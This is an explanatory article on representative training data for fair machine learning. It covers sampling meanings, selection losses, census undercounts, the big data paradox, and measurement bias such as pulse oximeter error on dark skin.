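# Representative training data and the limits of real-world data collection for fair machine learning

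## What does it mean for training data to be representative?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of written rules. To build a model that recognises a disease, developers give a learning program training data, in this case thousands of past patients' records, each with a diagnosis. The program adjusts the model until its predictions match those diagnoses as closely as possible. Such models often work worse for people who are rare or badly described in the training data, and the same problem occurs in lending, hiring and face recognition. Fair machine learning is the field that studies these gaps in performance and tries to close them.

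A common proposal is to collect "representative" data, and the European Union's AI Act requires "sufficiently representative" datasets for high-risk systems. But the word has several meanings, and a dataset can fully satisfy one while failing another.

### A city and its 1%

Suppose a city of one million residents wants a model that estimates, from a medical record, whether a patient has a certain disease. The residents are the *target population*, meaning all the people on whom doctors will use the model. Developers can rarely draw from a target population directly, so they draw from a *sampling frame*, a list or source such as the city's hospital records, which leaves out residents who have never been to hospital. The records they take from the frame are the *sample*, which here becomes the training set.

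A *group* is a subset of the population defined by one or more attributes, such as age, sex, skin tone or language. A group defined by several attributes at once, such as "women over 70 with dark skin", is an *intersectional group*. A *tail population* is a group that is rare in the target population, rare in the data, or both. One group in this city is a tail population because it makes up only 1% of residents, or 10,000 people. A large group can also be a tail population if it is rare in the data. Women are half of the city, for example, but they would be scarce in records from a hospital for military veterans.

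### The competing meanings

In four papers published in 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller examined what writers mean by "representative sampling". They found nine meanings, which Ochsner (2021), in *Representativeness of Surveys and its Analysis*, reduces to six by folding three subtypes into their parent. One of the six is an assurance of quality without evidence, and another is a placeholder that the writer promises to make precise later. The four substantive meanings are a miniature of the population, a typical case, the absence of selective forces, and coverage. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, call "representative" a suitcase word, one that packs many meanings together, and conclude that it "can rarely stand alone".

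Most people probably picture a representative dataset as a miniature of the population. The Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær, who argued for sampling at the International Statistical Institute in 1895, spoke of an "approximate miniature" of the population. In the example, a miniature of 10,000 records contains exactly 100 people from the 1% group. It is harder to match the population on many attributes at once. Ochsner repeats an old calculation with eight ordinary variables, including sex, marital status, family size and income level, each with two to six categories. These produce 57,600 combinations, so a sample of 10,000 would leave at least 47,600 of them empty. Any real miniature therefore matches the population only on the few attributes that somebody chose.

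Before Kiær, many investigators gathered information on typical people and deliberately avoided extreme ones. *The rise of survey sampling* (Bethlehem, 2009) traces this practice in the popular surveys of the later nineteenth century to Adolphe Quetelet's idea of the "average man". The idea persists in *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026), which proposes a way of choosing training examples and scores an example as representative if it contains many of the features most frequent in the whole dataset. By that standard, a member of a tail population will often count as unrepresentative, which is close to the opposite of what fairness researchers want the word to mean.

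Absence of selective forces means that nothing about a person affects whether that person ends up in the data. For surveys, Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, define this strictly as everyone having the same probability of responding. Nobody can observe an individual's probability, so they add a weaker, testable version in which the average probability is equal across the categories of a chosen variable. In their example, a Dutch household survey from 1998, a second month of interviewing raised the response rate from 47.2% to 59.7% but made the respondents look less like the population. People with a parent born abroad made up 15.0% of those selected for the survey, but only 12.9% of respondents after the first month and 12.5% after the second.

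Random selection removes selective forces, but it does not guarantee that the sample is a miniature of the population. Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, points out that Kiær wanted both a fair procedure and a matching sample, but a fair procedure can by chance produce a sample that doesn't match. A random draw of 10,000 city residents will usually contain between 80 and 120 members of the 1% group. In a 1934 paper that shaped modern survey practice, Jerzy Neyman applied the term "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. Chasalow and Levy explain that, on his view, people may have unequal chances of selection as long as the statistician knows those chances and can correct for them with weights. A sample in which the 1% group supplies half the records can therefore come from a representative method. *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning*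 (2026) extends Neyman's idea to machine learning and defines "representative training" by how developers select the training set from a finite population.

Coverage requires a dataset to include every relevant kind of person, in any proportion. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, nickname it "Noah's Ark". One member per group would meet this requirement but is too few to learn from, so a stricter version, *enough data on each group*, sets a minimum count. In an example from *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025), a medical dataset needs at least 200 records per subgroup, so a subgroup with 150 falls short. The right minimum depends more on the task than on the size of the group. Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023), in *Representation in AI Evaluations*, imagine a detector of hate speech in Portuguese. Brazilian text would dominate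 a random sample from the web, but one word means a queue in Portugal and is a slur in Brazil, and the speech of Angola and Mozambique adds further complications. The number of examples needed to capture each community's usage need not be proportional to its population.

Dataset builders tend to favour coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 140 papers that introduced datasets in 2021, 108 at NeurIPS and 32 at the computer-vision conference ICCV. Coverage appeared in 61% of the NeurIPS papers and 84% of the ICCV papers, while the miniature appeared in 14% and 31%. Some papers used both.

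### Representative and still too thin

Take the perfect miniature again: 10,000 records, 100 from the small group. If 5% of the group has the disease, the training set holds five sick members. If women over 70 make up 5% of the group, it holds five of those, and quite possibly none of them is ill. No learning program can work out from five cases how the disease looks in these people, supposing it looks different. (If it looks the same in everyone, the other 9,900 records teach the model what it needs, and 100 may be plenty.)

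To reach 1,000 members of the group, developers can either keep the proportions and collect 100,000 records in total, or add 900 records from the group alone. The second option costs far less, but it raises the group's share of the training set, its *allocation*, from 1% to about 9%, so the data no longer match the population's proportions. Which allocation is best is a separate question, and the conflict between keeping the proportions and having enough members of the group exists whatever the answer.

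### What the average conceals

A developer who looks only at overall accuracy may never notice the problem, for a reason that fits in one line. Call a model's expected error on members of a group its *group risk*. If every resident belongs to exactly one group, the overall risk is the average of the group risks weighted by population share, as Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write it:

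$$R = \sum_g \gamma_g R_g$$

Here $\gamma_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the target population and $R_g$ is its group risk. Suppose the city's model is wrong for 5% of the majority and 30% of the small group. The overall error is 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 30% = 5.25%. If the model were wrong for 5% of both groups, the overall error would be 5.00%. The difference of 0.25 percentage points is easy to overlook, but it represents 2,500 extra wrong diagnoses in a group of 10,000 people. Even if the model were wrong about every member of the small group, the overall error would be only 5.95%.

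The same arithmetic applies to training, which ordinarily minimises average error over the training set. With proportional data, halving the small group's error from 30% to 15% improves the average by 0.15 points, and so does reducing the majority's error from 5.00% to about 4.85%. The two improvements count equally towards the training objective. Testing has the same weakness. Bergman and colleagues warn that the majority dominates the score when a test set mirrors the population.

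Researchers therefore report other measures next to the average:

- The *gap in error rates* is the difference between two groups' error rates, 25 points in the city. Researchers often split it into missed cases and false alarms. *Equalised odds* demands that both rates be equal across groups, and *equal opportunity* demands only that the model find the same share of true cases in each.
- *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group that the model serves least well, here 70%. Unlike a gap, it cannot improve merely because the model gets worse for everyone else.
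- *Calibration by group* holds if predicted risks come true at the stated rate within each group: of the members to whom the model gives a 20% chance of disease, about 20% have it.

Another measure, *demographic parity*, requires the distribution of predictions to be the same in every group, regardless of the true labels. It is poorly suited to diagnosis because disease rates can differ between groups, but many experiments use it.

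### What each choice costs

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard used two of these measures to compare a miniature with coverage on real data. Using US Census Bureau survey records of 195,665 Californians with jobs, they fitted linear models that predict the logarithm of income from nine attributes. White people made up 62.2% of the data and Native Americans 0.9%. Each training sample held 31,306 people. The miniature matched the population on age, sex and race. One coverage sample favoured people with unusual combinations of attributes (density sampling), and another favoured sets of people who differ strongly from one another. Lower numbers are better in every column, and the two right-hand columns compare White with Native American people.

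| Training sample | Mean squared error | Departure from demographic parity | Departure from equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miniature | 0.7915 | 0.2401 | 0.0017 |
| Coverage by density | 0.8321 | 0.1637 | 0.0010 |
| Coverage by dissimilarity | 0.7989 | 0.2144 | 0.0015 |

Density sampling raised the average error by about 5% and cut the two disparities by roughly a third and two fifths. The other coverage method raised the error by about 1% and reduced the disparities correspondingly little, so the trade-off here is real but modest. The experiment doesn't report the model's error on the small group, which is what a patient in that group would most want to know. The disparity columns compare distributions of predictions instead. A linear model with nine inputs can also learn a good deal from the 280 or so Native Americans in the miniature, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when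 data are truly scarce.

The ranking changed when the Californian models were tested on the other 49 states and Puerto Rico. The density-trained model had the lower error in 41 of those 50 places. The value of a miniature depends on how closely the population it copies matches the one that will use the model.

A similar problem arises in skin cancer detection. In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) trained five image classifiers on HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 images of skin lesions from Austria and Australia. Images of lighter skin outnumber those of darker skin by about 20 to 1, which they say roughly matches the population the images came from. They tested the classifiers on images from Bogotá, 107 of lighter skin and 58 of darker skin. For one classifier, precision (the share of lesions flagged as malignant that were malignant) was 0.897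 on lighter skin and 0.484 on darker skin. Sensitivity (the share of malignant lesions that the classifier caught) was 0.886 on lighter skin and 0.789 on darker skin, but this difference could be due to chance because the samples are small.

Most of the precision gap comes from the make-up of the test set. The reported rates imply that 19 of the 58 darker-skinned images showed malignant lesions, of which the classifier caught 15 while raising 16 false alarms. At least 79 of the 107 lighter-skinned images showed malignant lesions. At the same hit and false-alarm rates, false alarms make up a larger share of alarms where disease is rarer. If three quarters of the darker-skinned images had also shown malignant lesions, the same rates would have produced a precision of about 0.85. Morales-Forero and colleagues are right that proportional data guarantee nothing about performance in a small group,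 but the formula above supports that claim better than these 165 images do.

### Too few people, or people badly recorded

HAM10000 also does not record skin tone, so researchers cannot use it alone to check how well a model works for people with dark skin. Adding more images of them would not fix this.

A *measurement gap* is a difference between groups in how accurately the data record features, outcomes or group membership. A *sampling gap* is a shortage of people from a group. Either the group's share of the data is below its share of the target population, or the data include too few of its members to learn from. A sample that exactly matches a city's demographic proportions has no shortage of the first kind, but it may well include too few people from a small group.

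Suppose now that 6% of the small group has the disease, but local doctors miss a third of those cases, so the records show 4%. A model trained on 100 members of the group will estimate the rate badly, while one trained on 100,000 similar records will estimate it precisely at 4%, which is wrong. If developers test the model against diagnoses from the same doctors, it will appear accurate, because the $R_g$ in the formula will be calculated from the same flawed diagnoses. Rolf and colleagues assume in their analysis that evaluation is meaningful for every group, and they note that where measurement is at fault, more thorough collection is unlikely to help without some further intervention. The city could close its sampling gap by recruiting more members of the group, but to close the measurement gap it would have to re-examine some of them with a better test.

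## Why do real datasets leave some people out?

People reach a dataset through a series of stages, and every stage loses some of them. A person has to appear in the sampling frame, have access to the service or device that records the data, agree to take part, stay in until collection ends, and survive the cleaning and filtering afterwards. A group's chance of getting all the way through, its *selection probability*, is the product of its pass rates:

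$$\pi_g = p_{g,1} \times p_{g,2} \times \cdots \times p_{g,K}$$

Here $p_{g,k}$ is the share of group $g$'s remaining members who pass stage $k$, where the remaining members are those who passed every earlier stage. If the group makes up a share $\gamma_g$ of the target population, its share of the finished dataset is $\gamma_g \pi_g$ divided by the sum of that product over all groups.

In this example, a group of 50,000 people makes up 5% of the city's one million residents. The developers collect data only once, so nobody can drop out partway, which leaves four stages. The pass rates below are invented.

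| Stage | Everyone else | The group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the frame | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Has access | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Agrees | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Survives cleaning | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.3 |
| All four | 0.41 | 0.098 | 4.2 |

The dataset ends up with about 4,900 members of the group and 389,900 other residents, so the group makes up 1.2% of it. No single stage looks disastrous, but together the stages make other residents 4.2 times as likely to be included as members of the group. Even closing the widest of the four gaps, by giving the group the same access as everyone else, would raise its share only to 2.0%.

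Each rate has to be measured among people who passed the earlier stages. Members of the group who own a smartphone may be more willing than the rest to share their data. If so, multiplying an ownership rate from one study by a whole-group consent rate from another would understate how many pass both stages.

### Missing from the list

A national census comes closer than almost any other list to covering a whole population, and statisticians have measured its gaps. After the 2020 US count, the Census Bureau (2022) surveyed a separate sample of households and matched the people it found to census records. The survey estimated that the census total was too low by 0.24%, or 782,000 people, which is within the survey's margin of error. The counts for some groups were much less accurate. In this table, minus signs mark overcounts.

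| Group | Net undercount, 2010 | Net undercount, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | 4.88% | 5.64% |
| Hispanic people | 1.54% | 4.99% |
| Black people | 2.06% | 3.30% |
| Children under 5 | 0.72% | 2.79% |
| Non-Hispanic White people | −0.83% | −1.64% |
| Asian people | 0.00% | −2.62% |

The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) concluded that differences in coverage between groups had grown since 2010, even though the total population counts were accurate in both censuses. The increases in the undercount of Black people and of reservations could be due to chance, but the increase for Hispanic people could not. The Congressional Research Service (2025) lists Black and Hispanic people, residents of reservations, young children, renters and men aged 18 to 49 as persistently undercounted from 1990 to 2020.

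Net figures hide much larger errors, just as average accuracy does. The Census Bureau estimated that the 2020 count failed to record 18.8 million people correctly. Duplicates, other mistaken entries and records filled in by statistical estimation almost offset these errors in the total. The matching survey also excludes nursing homes, college dormitories and remote parts of Alaska. A second check, based on birth and death records and other data, put the undercount of children under 5 at 5.4%, nearly twice the survey's estimate.

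Even so, the census misses few people compared with the invented city. The share of Native Americans on reservations that it counted was about 93% of the share for non-Hispanic White people. Frames that rely on contact details miss more. Household Pulse, a US government survey that began during the COVID-19 pandemic, could invite only households whose email address or mobile number was on file. These made up about 81% of the addresses on the census's master list, according to *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021).

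Medical datasets usually draw on the patients of a few hospitals or research centres. Developers have trained much of the published clinical AI in the United States on data from patients in a handful of states, mainly California, Massachusetts and New York. People of European ancestry make up the great majority of participants in studies that link genes to disease, although they are a minority of the world's population.

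### Access to a camera

A photograph can enter a web-scraped dataset only if somebody had a camera and put it online. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) tabulated where the images in several well-known collections come from. COCO is a standard collection for object recognition, and researchers use FACET and MIAP to test whether vision models treat people equally. The figures are percentages of images.

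| Region or income level | COCO | FACET | MIAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Asia and Oceania | 11.4 | 36.2 | 14.3 |
| Europe | 34.2 | 49.8 | 36.2 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| North America | 48.3 | 7.7 | 42.8 |
| High-income countries | 89.1 | 54.0 | 87.5 |
| Middle-income countries | 10.5 | 45.0 | 12.0 |
| Low-income countries | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

North America, as this table defines it, has about 5% of the world's people, and Africa has nearly a fifth. COCO therefore has roughly 60 times as many images per resident from North America as from Africa.

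Kirillov and colleagues (2023) estimated these numbers in *Segment Anything* by inferring the country where each picture was taken. The columns for FACET and MIAP describe the larger collections they were drawn from, SA-1B and Open Images. For SA-1B, Kirillov and colleagues licensed 11 million pictures from a company that works directly with photographers. The change of supplier cut North America's share to 7.7%, but Africa's stayed about as low as in COCO. However, SA-1B's 300,000 images from Africa contain 28 million outlined objects, ten times as many as any earlier dataset had for the whole world. So SA-1B underrepresents Africa by share, but it may still have enough African images to learn from for some tasks.

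Access also varies within a city. BDD100K is a collection of driving videos that drivers recorded and uploaded. *REVISE* (2020), a study of bias in image datasets, sorted New York's ZIP codes into ten bands by average income. The two wealthiest bands had far more images than the others, both per square mile and per resident. Images from richer areas were also more likely to show cyclists and pedestrians. A self-driving system trained on these videos would therefore have fewer examples of poorer streets and could misjudge what is on them.

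### Agreeing, and staying in

The Household Pulse survey sent roughly a million invitations per wave, and in late March 2021 about 76,000 people answered. Adults with no education beyond high school are 39% of US adults but were only 14% of respondents, while people with postgraduate degrees are 11% of adults and were 26% of respondents. By these figures from Bradley and colleagues, someone with a postgraduate degree was between six and seven times as likely to appear in the raw data as someone who had stopped at high school. Black adults, 12% of the population, supplied 7% of responses. Some people could not be invited because they had no email address or mobile number on file, so refusals don't explain all of these gaps.

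Asking for consent doesn't guarantee a balanced image collection. Casual Conversations, a set of videos of consenting participants for testing fairness, came entirely from North America. Its second version added people from Asia and Latin America but nobody from Africa or Europe. Xiang and colleagues built their own consented collection, FHIBE, partly to fill such gaps.

If a study follows people over time, small differences in drop-out rates compound. Suppose the city's developers need five years of records, and each year they keep 85% of the group, whose members move house more often, and 95% of other residents. After five years they have 44% of the group and 77% of the others. The group's share of the dataset, already down to 1.2%, falls to 0.7%. Outcomes can also be missing because of someone else's decision. For example, a bank learns about repayment only from the applicants it approved.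 This is called the *selective labels* problem.

### What cleaning removes

Developers train language models on huge collections of web pages, after filtering out those that are in the wrong language, offensive or apparently low in quality. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, studied how this affects African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many African Americans speak. They used a classifier to find the variety in 12 collections, where it made up between 0.0009% and 0.18% of documents. The lowest figure came from FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text, and the highest from RedPajama-v2, which has had relatively little filtering.

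One of the collections, C4, exists both with and without a block list that removes pages containing certain words, so the list's effect can be measured. The list cut the whole collection by 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million, but it cut the documents classified as African American Language by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604. A separate program that recognises 17 grammatical constructions, such as "he be driving", found each of them less often in the filtered version. The list did some of what its makers intended, because it also removed many texts that native speakers judged offensive or stereotyped, and dropping it would bring those back.

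Deas and colleagues then gave 16 newer filters equal numbers of web pages in African American Language and in the mainstream English associated with White Americans. Thirteen of the 16 were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language. But the classifier that chose the pages makes many mistakes, which weakens this result. When three native speakers checked its choices in C4, they found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts it had given a 0.5 to 0.6 probability of being African American Language, but in only 23.0% of those it had scored above 0.9. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The filter experiment used pages with a probability of at least 0.8, so some filters may have been removing such lists rather than pages written in the dialect.

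A second experiment avoided that problem by using texts of known origin. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of everyday African American speech than song lyrics or tweets. But few such transcripts are online, and Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources, which comes before filtering, affects the variety's share of the data more than the filters do.

Small languages face a similar risk. A language filter keeps only pages that resemble its training text, and developers have little training text for small languages. Even the classifier in this study confused related varieties. The native speakers found a passage of Hawaiian Creole among the pages it had labelled African American Language.

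### Why size does not cure selection

Even a very large dataset usually won't make up for these losses. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula that shows why.

Suppose researchers want the average of some quantity $Y$ over a population of $N$ people. For vaccination, $Y$ is 1 for a vaccinated person and 0 for anyone else. Let $R$ be 1 for each person in the dataset and 0 for everyone else, and let $f = n/N$ be the fraction of the population included. The average in the data is the population mean of $R \times Y$ divided by $f$. Subtracting the true average leaves the covariance of $R$ and $Y$ divided by $f$. A covariance equals the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Putting these together gives

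$$\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Y}_N = \rho_{R,Y} \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_Y$$

The left-hand side is the error. On the right, $\rho_{R,Y}$ is the correlation between being included and the outcome, and it is positive if vaccinated people are more likely to be in the data. The middle term shrinks as the dataset covers more of the population, and $\sigma_Y$ is the outcome's spread. The formula holds however people got into the data, as long as the recorded values are correct.

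In a simple random sample from a population of $N$ people, the correlation is zero on average, and its typical size is about $1/\sqrt{N-1}$, which is tiny when the population is large. When people select themselves, the correlation need not be that small. If it is $\rho$, the error is $\rho\sqrt{N-1}$ times the standard error of a random sample of the same size, so the same correlation makes this ratio larger in a larger population. Meng found this pattern in survey data from the 2016 US presidential election. In states with more voters, Donald Trump's actual vote share tended to fall further outside the survey's usual margin of error.

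The US vaccination campaign of 2021 allowed an unusually clear test of survey accuracy. Bradley and colleagues compared three surveys with official counts of first doses, which showed how wrong each survey was.

| Survey | Responses | Sampling frame | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Addresses with an email or phone contact | 14 points |
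| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Online panel recruited by post | 4.2 points |

By the end of May, the Facebook survey put uptake at 70%, while the official figure was 53% (*Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say*, Harvard Gazette, 2021). The survey reached roughly one in a thousand of the country's approximately 255 million adults, so the middle term of the formula is about 32. The spread $\sigma_Y$ is about 0.5. Leaving aside the survey's weights, an error of 0.17 requires a correlation of only about 0.01. A random sample of about nine people would have the same expected error. Yet the textbook margin of error for 250,000 responses is about 0.2 percentage points, so the survey looked extremely precise even though it was off by 17 percentage points, which Meng calls the big data paradox.

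A self-selected dataset estimates a population average about as well as a random sample of $f / ((1-f)\rho^2)$ people, where $f$ is the fraction of the population in the dataset and $\rho$ is the correlation between being in the dataset and the quantity being averaged. If $\rho$ is 0.05, data on half of all US eligible voters, some 115 million people, would give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

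Weighting the responses did not solve the problem. Household Pulse's estimate was still more than ten points too high, even though its weights covered education and race, which the Facebook survey's did not. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of Axios–Ipsos by age and gender alone, much as the Facebook survey did. The reweighted wave overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period, so recruitment must explain most of the difference. Axios–Ipsos lends tablets and internet access to panel members who have none at home. Removing the 21 people in this group from the wave raised its estimate by half a point.

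Small surveys can be inaccurate too. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined missed the official figure. But in India, the larger of two surveys was again the less accurate. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports an average error of 37% for a version of the Facebook survey with a median of 25,000 responses, and 14% for a survey with 2,700.

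The stage at which selection occurs also matters, because $N$ in the formula is the number of people still eligible at that stage. If the households that Household Pulse couldn't contact differ from the rest, $N$ is all 255 million adults, and the correlation is multiplied by about 16,000. If the bias comes only from people who ignored their invitations, $N$ is about one million and the multiplier is 1,000. About half of those invited to Axios–Ipsos respond, so its $N$ could be as small as 2,000, with a multiplier of 45. For the same correlation, a bad frame harms the estimate much more than a bad response rate, unless biases at different stages cancel.

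The Facebook survey's operators accept that it overestimated vaccination, but they argue in *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021) that they designed it to detect changes and compare places, which a constant bias would not prevent. In their simulations, a random sample needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the 50 states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did on 27 March 2021, one of its worst dates, and between 15,000 and 20,000 by summer. They also point out that some respondents may have answered incorrectly, in which case the calculated correlation reflects wrong answers as well as selection.

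Their ranking result is convincing, and a figure of nine people doesn't describe the survey's value for every purpose. The defence is weaker for trends, because the survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, which exaggerated the speed of the campaign. The survey's value for comparing places depends on its bias being similar in each, but the stages described above affect groups very differently.

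Suppose 5% of residents in the invented city have the disease, both in the group and outside it, and sick people are slightly more likely to be in the data, with a correlation of 0.05 in both populations. The formula gives a recorded disease rate of 6.3% for other residents and 8.3% for the group, whose rate is higher because the data include a smaller fraction of its members. For estimating the disease rate, the 389,900 records of other residents are about as accurate as a random sample of 280 people, and the group's 4,900 records are about as accurate as a random sample of 43. Testing a finished model on the same records has the same problem, because $Y$ can also be the model's error on each person.

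## How can people be in the data and still be measured wrongly?

Meng's formula holds only if the recorded values are correct. They often are not, and a measurement gap between groups can arise in at least five ways. An instrument may be less accurate on some people's bodies. Developers may rely on a *proxy*, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters, and the proxy may mean different things in different groups. Doctors may miss more cases of a disease in one group than in another. An earlier decision may determine whose outcomes are observed, which is called the selective labels problem. Finally, a person's record may contain too little information to predict anything.

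### A precise estimate of the wrong number

Take two groups, A and B, in which 20% of people have a disease. Doctors diagnose 90% of the cases in group A but only 60% in group B, and they never diagnose a healthy person by mistake. If $p_g$ is the true rate of disease in group $g$ and $s_g$ is the share of cases that doctors diagnose, the recorded rate is

$$q_g = s_g \times p_g$$

The records therefore show 18% in group A and 12% in group B, although the groups are equally ill. As in the city whose doctors missed a third of cases, more records only make the wrong figure more precise:

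| Random records from group B | Typical estimate of the disease rate, with 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 12% ± 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 12% ± 2.0 points |
| 10,000 | 12% ± 0.6 points |
| 100,000 | 12% ± 0.2 points |

None of these ranges includes 20%.

A model trained on records with missed cases will underestimate risk. If doctors miss 10% of cases in group A and 40% in group B, whatever the symptoms, a patient whose true risk is 50% gets a predicted risk of 45% in group A and 30% in group B. A clinic that treats patients with a predicted risk above 40% will then treat members of group A once their true risk passes 44%, but members of group B only once it passes 67%. Developers who check calibration against the same records will find it perfect in both groups. The model will also rank patients within group B correctly.

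All this assumes that the model can tell the groups apart, from a recorded attribute or something correlated with it, such as an address. If it couldn't, and the groups were the same size, it would understate risk by a quarter in both groups. Extra inputs are usually harmless or useful to a well-trained model, but this no longer holds when the labels are faulty. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues more generally that an input can improve predictions of the recorded outcome while worsening predictions of the real one.

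### A fingertip reading that depends on skin

A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip and shines light through it to estimate oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs some of that light. The definitive test uses a sample of arterial blood. Hospitals often have both measurements for the same patient, so researchers can check the oximeter against the blood test.

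A 2020 study used records from the University of Michigan Hospital and from intensive care units at 178 hospitals. The researchers selected oximeter readings between 92% and 96%, which look acceptable, and counted how often a blood sample taken within ten minutes of the reading showed a saturation below 88%, which is too low.

| Hospitals | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2020 | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) | 88 of 749 (11.7%) |
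| 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) | 160 of 939 (17.0%) |

The oximeter missed low oxygen roughly three times as often in Black patients. However, these records list race but not skin tone. Recorded race is sometimes wrong, and it is only a rough guide to skin tone.

In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin tone directly by holding a light meter against the back of the hand. In 903 patients across 24 intensive care units, they tested five inexpensive oximeters that England's National Health Service had supplied to COVID-19 patients at home. At the same true oxygen saturation, the devices read between 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin.

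Even a small error can matter because the home scheme told patients to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. When true saturation was 92% or less, between 1.2% and 26.9% of readings on light skin were above 94%, depending on the device, compared with 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin. False alarms were less common on dark skin.

A small shift matters this much because many patients are close to the cut-off. If a device's random errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, about 16% of readings for a patient with a true saturation of 92% will be above 94%. If the device also reads 1 point too high, 31% will. Yet the usual measure of an oximeter's accuracy, the root-mean-square error or ARMS, rises only from 2.0 to 2.2. Martin and colleagues found no consistent pattern in ARMS across skin tones. One reason is that all five devices read too low at high saturations, so an upward shift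 there brings readings closer to the true value.

The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) summarises EquiOx, a study of 631 intensive-care patients in San Francisco that found something similar. The oximeters read too low by a median of 1.7 points, and this error was smaller on darker skin, with an adjusted difference of 0.5 points between dark and light skin. But readings that were too high, which can hide low oxygen, were more common among patients with dark skin.

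Martin and colleagues reject the simple view that oximeters work worse on dark skin, because much of the difference between skin tones lies in which mistakes the devices make. Developers could correct that part if they had enough patients with known skin tone and arterial samples. They could not correct the whole difference, because the devices also tended to get worse at distinguishing patients with low oxygen from the rest as skin got darker.

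The amount of harm from the extra missed cases is less certain. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concludes that patients with undetected low oxygen have worse outcomes than other patients, but that the evidence is insufficient to say whether the clinical effects differ by race.

The obvious fix is a better oximeter, and the rules for testing oximeters are changing. The previous international standard required observations from only ten people and did not mention skin tone. Its replacement, ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), requires more participants with a more even spread of pigmentation, lowers the maximum allowed ARMS, and requires manufacturers to measure how much a device's bias differs between skin tones. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance in January 2025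 that recommends testing on at least 150 people, and its *Pulse Oximeters* page still listed the guidance as a draft in mid-2026. Martin and colleagues think the draft is too lenient because it would accept a difference of 1.5 points between dark and light skin, which is about the largest difference they found.

Manufacturers have begun to respond. In June 2026, Medtronic announced FDA clearance of an oximeter it had tested on the full range of skin tones. A month later, *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reported an ARMS of 1.6% across diverse skin tones for a new Philips sensor. That is accurate by the usual measure, but ARMS had failed to reveal the gap in missed cases. Doctors would need the rate of missed cases for each skin tone to know whether the gap has closed.

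### How a bad reading becomes a missing diagnosis

An instrument's error can end up in the outcomes that developers use as labels. In sleep apnoea, breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during the night. Clinics grade its severity by counting these events, and under a common rule, an event counts only if the oximeter shows a large enough drop in blood oxygen.

Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a test of this rule in two American cohorts. Researchers identified breathing events from airflow and checked how many came with a 4% drop in oxygen. The proportion was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in one cohort and 20% lower in the other. When they scored events by the heart's response instead, they found no comparable difference.

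Clinics commonly grade sleep apnoea as moderate once it reaches 15 events an hour. A White patient with 18 counted events an hour would be graded moderate, while a Black patient with the same disturbances might have only about 14 counted and be graded mild. A model trained on those grades would learn to make the same error.

The researchers had no blood samples, so they cannot rule out that oxygen really fell less in Black participants. But the severity score based on heart rate was associated with later cardiovascular events or death among Black participants in both cohorts, while the scores based on oxygen showed no significant association. This suggests that the oximeter rule misses something important. Ali Azarbarzin, the study's first author, wants more accurate measurement and opposes separate thresholds by race.

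When the recorded outcome is wrong, the direct way to correct it is an audit, in which researchers give the best available test to a random sample of people. In the worked example, researchers who test 1,000 random members of group B should find about 200 who are ill, about 120 of whom doctors had already diagnosed. The estimated true rate is then 20%, give or take 2.5 points, and the estimated share of cases diagnosed is 60%, give or take 7 points. These 1,000 tests give a better estimate of how common the disease is than 100,000 unaudited records would. Dividing the recorded 12% by 0.6 then gives the correct rate for the whole group.

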